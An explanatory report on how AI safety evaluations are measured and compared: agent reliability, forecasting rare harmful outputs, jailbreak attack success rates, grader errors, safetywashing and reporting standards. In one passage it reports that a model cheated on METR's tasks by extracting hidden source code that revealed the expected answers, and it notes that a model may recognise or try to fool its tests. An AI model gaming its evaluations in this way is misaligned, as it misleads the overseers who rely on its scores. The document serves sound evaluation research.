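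Pass@k is the better metric for dangerous capability, because someone who wants a weapon can discard nine bad designs and use the tenth. Pass@k overstates the danger if that person can't tell which design works, or if the developer closes the account after the first attempt. For reliability, pass^k is better, because a company that lets an agent issue refunds needs every refund to be correct.

Testers need to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and never on the rest, while another has a 70% chance on every task. Both average 70%. But over ten attempts per task, the first agent scores 70% on both metrics, while the second scores almost 100% on pass@k and 2.8% on pass^k. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from Princeton researchers on the draft testing guidance, points out that developers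 can target a fixed set of failures but not unpredictable ones. It asks that nobody present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

### How reliable are agents?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models, running them five times on each task from two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant. The other simulates customer service, and the paper used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The paper's 12 metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changes, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety.

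Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when given a reworded instruction with the same meaning.

Their metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, so readers also need the success rate. Using only five runs also distorts the score. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

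Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare disasters, as an average across hazards can. But their separate safety score is also an average over all tasks, with violations weighted by severity, so four mild violations count the same as one of the worst kind. Five runs of all 26 customer service tasks without a violation would also be weak evidence of safety, because even if all 130 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.3%.

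### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Testers can learn more from the same prompts if they measure how close each one came to producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful response, even if it hasn't yet done so. It then uses the ten riskiest prompts to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

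Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 of Hearth's queries have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks in size by one-third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then have at least a 0.2% chance, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about a 1.7% chance. A test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably find no failures and so would not reveal this risk.

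Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with automatically written queries about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than generating many responses but covers only one way of giving dangerous advice. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

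The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as real ones and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues checked them only on query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the original test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed to estimate the probability of a harmful one by altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it. If the original was 100 times less likely to do so, the response counts as one-hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to only one wording of a prompt, though harmless-looking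 rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

Both methods require testers to know which failure they are looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The method works like a gambler betting that this chance is below, say, 10%. The gambler wins a little after each session without a new kind of failure and loses more after each session with one, on terms that favour him only if he is right. If he is wrong, he has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times his stake, so the tester can stop when he gets there. This limit holds however many sessions are run, so testers can check after every session without weakening the guarantee.

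In simulations, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The simulations were based on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which the researchers sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The method also treats a formatting error and a deleted database alike if both are new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

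## When can two safety scores be compared?

Developers usually cite safety scores to make a comparison, such as that a new model is safer than the last one or than a competitor's. MLCommons's trademark rules limit such comparisons to a single benchmark and version, but that isn't enough to make them fair. Suppose Hearth and the maker of RivalBot each run the same public benchmark and report attack success rates of 10% and 20%. HearthChat is the safer chatbot only if five things matched:

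- **Items.** RivalBot may have faced a harder selection of prompts.
- **Definition of failure.** One company may count every response that isn't a refusal, and the other only usable instructions.
- **Accuracy of the grader.** RivalBot's responses may trigger more false alarms.
- **Effort allowed.** RivalBot may have faced ten attempts per prompt and HearthChat one.
- **System configuration.** Hearth may have tested its product with a filter, and its rival a bare model.

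Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for comparing scores. The scores must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical analogy. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old one are alive after three, we can't tell from these figures which drug is better, however many patients took part. They argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail one condition or the other.

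### One attempt or 392

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, not the share of all attacks that worked. Researchers differ on how many attempts to allow.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a paper that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the testers generated 392 responses to each request, had a scoring model pick the most harmful-looking one, and judged that. For the second, they took only one response to each request. Over 392 responses, even a 1% chance of harm per response makes at least one harmful response 98% likely. The first attack may still be stronger, but these two success rates can't show that it is.

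The researchers then ran their own tests on Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses to each request under each of many settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings made the model's output more random. More randomness lowered the risk on many requests, but it gave requests that had almost never produced harm a small chance of doing so, which adds up over 49 attempts.

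Another study compared 17 attacks, each allowed about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of one undisguised attempt. The baseline success rate for the smallest Llama 2 chat model was 31%, and the best attack reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues later made 50 undisguised attempts at each request and succeeded on 83%. They used a different grader, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable either, but most of the best attack's apparent advantage probably came from repetition.

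The same study's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even if every chatbot is given the same items, one that answers the dating question would get a worse score than one that refuses, without being any less safe.

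### Equal systems, unequal scores

Suppose HearthChat and RivalBot each give 1,000 responses to attacks, of which 500 are truly unsafe. The graders judge 80% of the responses correctly in both tests, but they make different mistakes.

| | HearthChat | RivalBot |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe responses | 500 | 500 |
| Unsafe responses flagged | 380 | 450 |
| Safe responses flagged | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
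| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

HearthChat seems 14 percentage points safer than RivalBot, though the two are equally unsafe. Readers couldn't detect this problem from the graders' published accuracy, because both graders are 80% accurate. The accuracy and the reported rates match an example from Chouldechova and colleagues. If only 1% of each chatbot's responses were unsafe and the graders kept their error rates unchanged, they would still label 16.6% of HearthChat's responses and 30.6% of RivalBot's as unsafe.

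Using the same grader for both chatbots may not make their safety scores comparable, because a grader's error rates depend on which chatbot's responses it grades. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a safe way of responding that two graders often wrongly labeled harmful. The graders rarely made this error with other models.

If testers know each grader's error rates, they can work backwards:

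true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

For HearthChat this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for RivalBot (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of each chatbot's responses, including some that the grader passed as safe. Small samples can make these estimates inaccurate. If the estimate of RivalBot's false positive rate were 25% instead of 30%, its corrected rate would be 54% instead of 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the grader's performance separately for each system and attack, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do.

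### Response length and strictness

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tried to standardise attack success rates. It found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Some graders searched the response for stock refusal phrases. With these graders, changing how much text the model could write changed the attack success rate by up to 30%, possibly because a short response can end before the model refuses. *HarmBench* fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or parts of words). It also checked graders on awkward cases, such as responses that refuse and then help anyway.

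Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that a response can avoid refusing and still be useless to a criminal. They tried to reproduce an attack with a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, uses this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, while specificity and convincingness are each rated from 0 to 1. A rambling response that doesn't refuse and rates 0.25 for both specificity and convincingness gets an overall score of 0.25. A grader that checks only for refusals would count the same response as a full success.

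Souly and colleagues compared nine graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench grader and the main version of StrongREJECT overstated it by about 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). Souly and colleagues say this happens because attacks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less competent, so the attacks that prevent the most refusals may also produce a lot of nonsense.

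Later tests of these graders have had mixed results. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six graders on the same human-labelled responses. On the first set of 400 responses, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. A newer grader called JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions, reached 92.3%.

The second set had 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people judged 73 (22%) to be successful attacks. The grader from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, agreed with people on 85.5%, but a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed on 78%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader would report an attack success rate of about 26%. This is fairly close to the human figure of 22% only because its 18 misses partly cancelled out its 30 false alarms, which might not happen on another model.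 Mu is a single independent author, and the creators of two of the graders each built one of the datasets. However, JADES came first on both datasets, so favouritism in its own dataset can't fully explain its lead.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a less favorable result for StrongREJECT. People checked responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent, but its counts add up to 6,642 responses, of which people judged 1,437 (22%) harmful. A grader can do well in Mu's test and badly in this one because some attacks generated up to 10,000 responses per request, very few of them harmful. An attack that makes more attempts produces more false alarms, so its measured success rate rises even if it is no better at producing harm.

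*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. Its finding that other graders did little better than chance applies to these flagged responses, which are hard cases, and not to ordinary refusals.

It also defines harm differently from StrongREJECT. Its labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. That definition suits testing whether a model's safeguards held, while StrongREJECT's suits testing what the attacker gained. Both are reasonable, but scores based on different definitions aren't comparable.

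### Different metrics with the same name

Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and recorded how each metric worked. Many had the same name but measured different things. Here are some of the families he describes:

| Name | What benchmarks measure under it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct moderation labels, correct factual answers, or obedience to rules |
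| Safety score | Keeping forbidden information secret, safety tailored to individual students, or a weighted score for medical safety |
| Refusal or compliance rate | Refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, declining when unsure, or following professional ethics |
| Attack success | All successes, successes after removing repeated strategies, successes graded by severity, or the reduction after adding a defence |
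| Composite score | Averages with equal weights, weights by subject or weights by difficulty, among others |

Refusal rates are probably the easiest scores to misread, since a 90% rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones. Solanke acknowledges that he didn't count the name collisions programmatically, so the catalogue shows that they occur but not how often.

He also classifies the GitHub repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as "stale", without defining the term. Some of these benchmarks could still be sound, since a fixed test may not need frequent updates. But if nobody maintains the code, later testers may have to replace a broken grader or harness, and their scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

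### When the scoring rule or harness decides the result

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

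| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Applying that rule to every model doesn't make the ranking fair, because a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so the ranking partly measures how often each model cheats. Counting cheating as success would reward a skill that the tasks weren't designed to measure. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude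 that Sol's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

The harness can matter just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that it must work out without instructions. The lower score comes from a "Standard" harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The higher one comes from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC-AGI-3 measures general capability, but the harness can also affect scores in tests of dangerous capability.

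The headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Lower effort settings cut the Standard score to as little as 17.5%, but the adapter score never fell below 96.7%.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Sol had also done much better with a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and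 condensed its history.

OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its products use. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparisons between companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface, but it will publish labeled scores from both setups. For dangerous capabilities, the product's settings seem more important, since a criminal would have them too and a generic harness could make a dangerous model look harmless. With either setup, readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable unless the developer discloses the configuration.

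### Safety scores that track capability

Two scores can meet all five conditions and still say little about safety, if the benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They checked how easily benchmarks allow this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths and medicine, and put them on a common scale.
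2. They found the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

If there are no ties, this correlation (Spearman's) is

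1 − (6 × sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
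| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people prefer | 78.7% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as well as a typical capability test. A developer could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce that the model was safer. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to capability.

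Two metrics for the same safety property can differ in how closely they track accuracy. A well-calibrated model answers correctly about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A metric based on the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

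Telling people how to use a benchmark may not be enough to prevent safetywashing. BBQ includes some unambiguous questions as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones, and scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues therefore want benchmark developers to design tests that don't track capability, and to publish each new test's correlation with it.

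However, a high correlation doesn't show that a test is irrelevant to safety. A chatbot that believes fewer medical myths is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it became more capable. Ren and colleagues answer that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on other problems. This is a good reason to change research priorities, but a hospital choosing a chatbot today still needs to know which one repeats fewer myths.

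Ren and colleagues also seem too lenient on tests with strong negative correlations. They consider WMDP resistant to safetywashing because more capable models do worse on it. But a correlation of −87.5% means that capability predicts rankings on WMDP about as well as on ETHICS, so a model could look safer than another merely because it is less capable. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, as they acknowledge, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

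The correlations come from models available in 2024 and may not hold for current ones. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them as training methods change. More recently, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability improved much less than their accuracy, which suggests that greater capability still doesn't bring every desirable property. If HearthChat's truthfulness score rises after an update, Hearth should also publish the change in its capability scores, and should credit its safety work only if truthfulness rose more than expected from the increase in capability.

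## How do experts agree on which metric to use?

Almost every metric misleads in some circumstances, and few testers know them all. Reinke and colleagues report 97 metrics from about 15 years of competitions in biomedical image analysis, where researchers write programs to find tumours in scans or track cells under a microscope. When they searched Google Scholar for the name of a metric plus words such as "pitfall", the median number of hits was 22,100. Mistakes also spread from one group to another. In 2018, the organisers of a well-known competition on outlining cells introduced a metric called "Mean Average Precision", which was already the name of a different metric, and several influential papers then copied the new version.

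The field responded with shared guidance. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for choosing a set of suitable metrics based on a description of the problem. It covers programs that classify images, find objects in them or outline those objects.

### Voting in rounds

Metrics Reloaded used a Delphi process, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Suppose 20 experts vote on whether safety benchmarks should always publish the rate for the worst hazard, and 12 say yes. The organisers send everyone the result and the arguments, without names. Some experts change their minds, and 17 (85%) say yes in the second round.

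Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment. It also makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, which *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives as a reason for choosing a Delphi process. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), which concerns robots that help remove blood clots, describes a panel that voted anonymously in three rounds and learned the level of agreement after each.

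Metrics Reloaded combined nine surveys with five workshops, so prominent members could influence the others in person. The process began in December 2020 with 30 experts from 25 institutions. Five groups then drafted recommendations, and a core team combined the drafts into decision trees. Members tested the trees, and the core team invited comments on social media, to which 186 researchers responded. Seven people who gave substantial feedback joined the panel. The people who designed each survey didn't answer it.

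By the end, the panel had 73 researchers from 65 institutions in 18 countries. They included leading members of the groups behind medical reporting guidelines such as CONSORT. Of the panel, 66% had a technical background, 7% a clinical one, 3% a biological one and 24% a mixture.

Each of the framework's ten components needed more than 75% agreement in the final vote. Nine passed in the first round, with 0% to 7% of members disagreeing. The core team then made small changes to wording and format and let any member veto them, but nobody did.

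The tenth component, on calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual results), caused the most trouble. The panel had planned to leave it out because research on it was changing quickly, but reversed this decision after requests from the public and set up a new expert group. Some members then objected that a well-calibrated score doesn't give the true risk for an individual case. For example, if 1 in 10,000 requests to a chatbot is dangerous, a monitor that scores every request at 0.01% is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives a request for a nerve gas recipe the same score as a harmless request. These members wanted to rely only on metrics such as the Brier score, which also reward a program for distinguishing between cases. The core team added a detailed rationale and revised the component twice, after which only one member disagreed.

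Safety researchers might vote differently on the same question, since Ren and colleagues see the Brier score's close link with accuracy as a drawback. A doctor wants a metric that rewards accuracy, while someone checking for safetywashing wants one that measures calibration separately from accuracy. A panel's vote on a metric is therefore of little use unless its members first agree on what the metric is for.

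### From fingerprint to metric

A researcher using Metrics Reloaded starts by filling in a "problem fingerprint", a list of yes/no and multiple-choice questions about the task. The first question is what kind of problem it is, such as classifying a whole image or finding objects within it. The others cover what the user cares about, the shape and size of the things in the image, the test data and the program's output. For example, a doctor planning radiotherapy and a biologist tracking cells could use the same type of program, but they should score it differently because the doctor needs the exact edge of a tumour, while the biologist may need only the centres of the cells.

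The answers then determine a path through the decision trees. For image classification, the path has up to four stops:

1. A metric that covers all the classes at once, such as accuracy or expected cost.
2. A metric for each class, such as sensitivity.
3. A metric that covers many thresholds, such as AUC.
4. A calibration metric, if the user needs one.

When two metrics are reasonable, the framework explains the trade-off and lets the user choose. It almost always recommends several metrics with different weaknesses. Under the framework, researchers should also ignore how they trained the program when choosing a metric. By the same logic, a developer that trained a chatbot on a particular reward shouldn't use that reward as its safety metric just because it is available.

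Finally, the researcher checks for known mistakes in applying the chosen metrics. For each metric, Maier-Hein and colleagues supply a "cheat sheet" and standard code for calculating it.

### Known pitfalls

The list of mistakes comes from a companion project, in which 62 experts used another Delphi process to identify 37 sources of pitfalls. Reinke and colleagues sort these into three groups. The last column of this table adds counterparts from safety testing.

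| Pitfall | Example from imaging | Counterpart in safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the task as the wrong kind of problem | A program that finds one large object outscores one that finds all three objects, because the metric counts pixels | Scoring single messages when the danger comes from the whole conversation |
| Choosing a metric that doesn't suit the problem | Accuracy treats mistaking a severe disease for a mild one like any other error | Counting an insult and a weapon recipe as one violation each |
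| Applying a suitable metric badly | One patient supplies most of the images and dominates the average | One template supplies most of the prompts |

The third group also includes differences in software. Two popular image benchmarks treat tied confidence scores differently when calculating average precision, so the same predictions can get different scores. Another problem, found in three of 138 competitions, was that the organisers unknowingly ranked programs on two versions of the same metric.

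Reinke and colleagues then checked how many of the pitfalls a researcher could have found without their list. They found 68% in research papers and 11% in online sources such as blog posts, with 8% in both, so 71% appeared in at least one of the two. They acknowledge that they probably missed some sources. But they could search for each pitfall by name, which a researcher without the list couldn't do, so a typical tester would probably discover far less than 71%.

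### A fingerprint for a chatbot monitor

Hearth's monitor sorts requests into dangerous and harmless ones, which is a classification task, so much of the fingerprint applies if we replace images with requests.

| Question | Hearth's answer | What Hearth should do |
|---|---|---|
| Are dangerous cases rare? | Yes, and much rarer in use than in the test | Recalculate precision for the real prevalence |
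| Is one kind of error worse? | Yes, a miss is far worse than a false alarm | Report expected cost and state the costs |
| What determines the threshold? | The number of flags reviewers can check | Report sensitivity at that threshold |
| Do the cases come in groups? | Yes, some people wrote many of the requests | Calculate results for each person before averaging |
| Are the labels uncertain? | Yes, experts disagree about some requests | Report the disagreement and its effect on the score |

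Hearth shouldn't choose to compensate for rare classes, because the framework would then suggest balanced accuracy, which would hide the false alarms that Hearth's reviewers have to deal with. Reinke and colleagues also list rare classes as a pitfall for AUC but not for average precision, so average precision is the better choice for summarising performance across many thresholds.

Expected cost deals with both rarity and unequal errors. For a monitor, it is

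(prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss) + ((1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm).

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is dangerous, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as 1, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has an expected cost of 0.020 per request. A stricter monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1% is slightly worse, at 0.021. But if a miss is only 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the stricter monitor is better, at 0.011 against 0.015. Hearth can use the framework to choose expected cost as its metric, but not to determine how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

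How the results are grouped can matter even more. Suppose Hearth's test has 500 dangerous requests. One hired attacker wrote 400 of them in a style the monitor always catches. Another 20 people wrote five each, and the monitor catches half of those 100. It therefore catches 450 of the 500, a sensitivity of 90%. If Hearth instead calculates the sensitivity for each person and averages the results, it gets 52%, which is a better guide to how the monitor will handle a new attacker.

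The framework offers less help with uncertain labels. It assumes that each case has one correct category, and the panel decided that labels on which experts differ were a separate topic. It does recommend reporting how much the labellers disagreed. Suppose two experts agree that 80 requests are dangerous and disagree about 40 more, and the monitor flags 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 40. Its sensitivity is 95% if only the agreed requests count as dangerous and 72% if the disputed ones do too. Hearth should publish both figures.

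### Which parts transfer to language models?

The questions about rarity, the consequences of errors, thresholds and grouping apply to any program that sorts cases into categories, including those that grade chatbot responses, but the questions about the shape and edges of objects have no obvious use for text.

Metrics Reloaded is harder to apply to tests of the chatbot itself, because its metrics compare a program's output with a reference answer, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour. But a chatbot could respond safely to a question about poisons in thousands of ways, so a grader has to judge each response, and the grader also makes mistakes.

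Unlike a scan, an AI model may also try to fool the program that evaluates it. A fingerprint for safety benchmarks would need extra questions, such as whether an attacker can try again, whether the model might recognise the test, and whether a high score is good or bad. Different answers would lead to different metrics, such as pass@k if an attacker can retry and recognise success.

### Checklists and formal standards

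A Delphi process is slow. Metrics Reloaded took two and a half years, longer than the 18 months between OpenAI's release of SWE-bench Verified and its decision to stop using it. The panel on synthetic data, which had a narrower topic, finished in about ten months.

A few researchers can write a checklist much faster. Carlini and others began one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) for people who test defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. It lists common mistakes as of 18 February 2019, and they planned to keep updating it online. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. They also warn that following the list blindly would probably do harm.

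There is only indirect evidence on whether later researchers followed this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacked thirteen published defences to see whether their designers had tested them properly, and found that some could fail in similar ways. This doesn't show how many designers had used the checklist, and a designer could have followed every item and still overlooked an attack. The source code for all thirteen defences was available publicly or on request, whereas reviewers of a batch of defences from 2018 had spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. Sharing code may have become more common, although the thirteen defences may not have been typical.

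Formal standards are a third option. In 2022, ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC TS 4213, which specifies methods for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full standard isn't yet possible. A buyer can name such a document in a contract, which is harder with a checklist that changes online. Because this one covers classification, it would help Hearth more with its monitor than with HearthChat's free-form responses.

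### What can a consensus establish?

When experts largely agree on a recommendation, they have few remaining objections to it, but researchers who follow it may not build better programs. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a list of correct metrics to check theirs against. They relied instead on expert votes, public comments and tests of the framework on sample problems, which don't measure whether patients benefit.

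The pass mark is also partly a convention. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a guideline for studies of research publications, cites 75% as the usual threshold and sets its own at 80%. If all 73 members of a panel vote, a component can pass the 75% mark with 18 votes against it. About seven members of the Metrics Reloaded panel had a purely clinical or biological background, so a component could have passed with 90% of the vote even if all seven had rejected it.

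The people missing or outnumbered on a panel may be those who know most about the harm. The breakdown of the Metrics Reloaded panel has no category for patients. The panel on clot-removal robots drew its members from attendees of an earlier meeting. A panel on safety metrics could easily consist of machine-learning researchers, many employed by developers whose models would be evaluated with those metrics. It would also need people who review flagged conversations, clinicians who treat self-harm, professional attackers and users of languages other than English. Organisers could publish each group's votes separately so that readers could see whether most clinicians had objected.

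There is little evidence on whether Metrics Reloaded has changed what researchers do. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, say that its presence at summer schools, seminars and professional societies has ensured "a wide reach". They have also released an online tool with shortcuts for 21 common tasks, which should make the framework easier to use. But all three helped create the framework, and they give no figures on whether researchers now choose better metrics.

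In competitions from 2018 to 2022, more than half of the organisers gave no justification for their metrics, and about another quarter cited common practice. Someone could repeat the count for competitions held since the framework appeared to see whether organisers now justify their metrics better, though even a large improvement might have other causes.

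## What should a report of a safety evaluation contain?

Suppose Hearth's testers have chosen a sensible metric, and the company announces that "HearthChat 3.1 has an attack success rate of just 3%". Readers can't tell much from this number because they don't know how many requests it covers, how many attempts the attackers had, who graded the responses, or whether Hearth's filter was on. Reporting standards are meant to ensure that reports include such details.

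*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria for benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. The three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist, then merged their drafts. They collected comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team reworded criteria that had caused trouble. This process was quicker and less formal than the Delphi process behind Metrics Reloaded, since the experts gave feedback but didn't vote.

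### STREAM's six groups of criteria

**Threat relevance (3 criteria).** A developer must describe the danger the test addresses, including the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the AI abilities that would help. In one sample answer, the attackers are a small group with at most undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer must explain which scores would count as strong evidence for or against the capability, and whether it chose them before the test. In the sample answer, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while a higher score only shows that more testing is needed. The developer must also print a sample question and answer, with any dangerous parts blacked out, and state whether the question is typical.

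The nine **test construction** criteria cover the number of questions, the format, the scoring, and who wrote and checked the answer key. A developer that changes someone else's test must disclose the changes. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model, so the scores aren't comparable with those from the original.

If people grade the answers, the report must state their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a model grades them, the report must name it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of human experts or another grader. These comparisons can change a conclusion. When OpenAI compared the jailbreak resistance of its models and Anthropic's, Claude models matched o3 in one scenario only after OpenAI allowed for the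 automated grader's mistakes.

STREAM is too lenient here, because a developer can get full credit by reporting a rank correlation between the grader and the experts. A grader that scored every answer 20 points higher than the experts did would have a perfect rank correlation and would still make the model look more capable than it is. For pass/fail verdicts, developers should publish the full table of correct verdicts, misses and false alarms.

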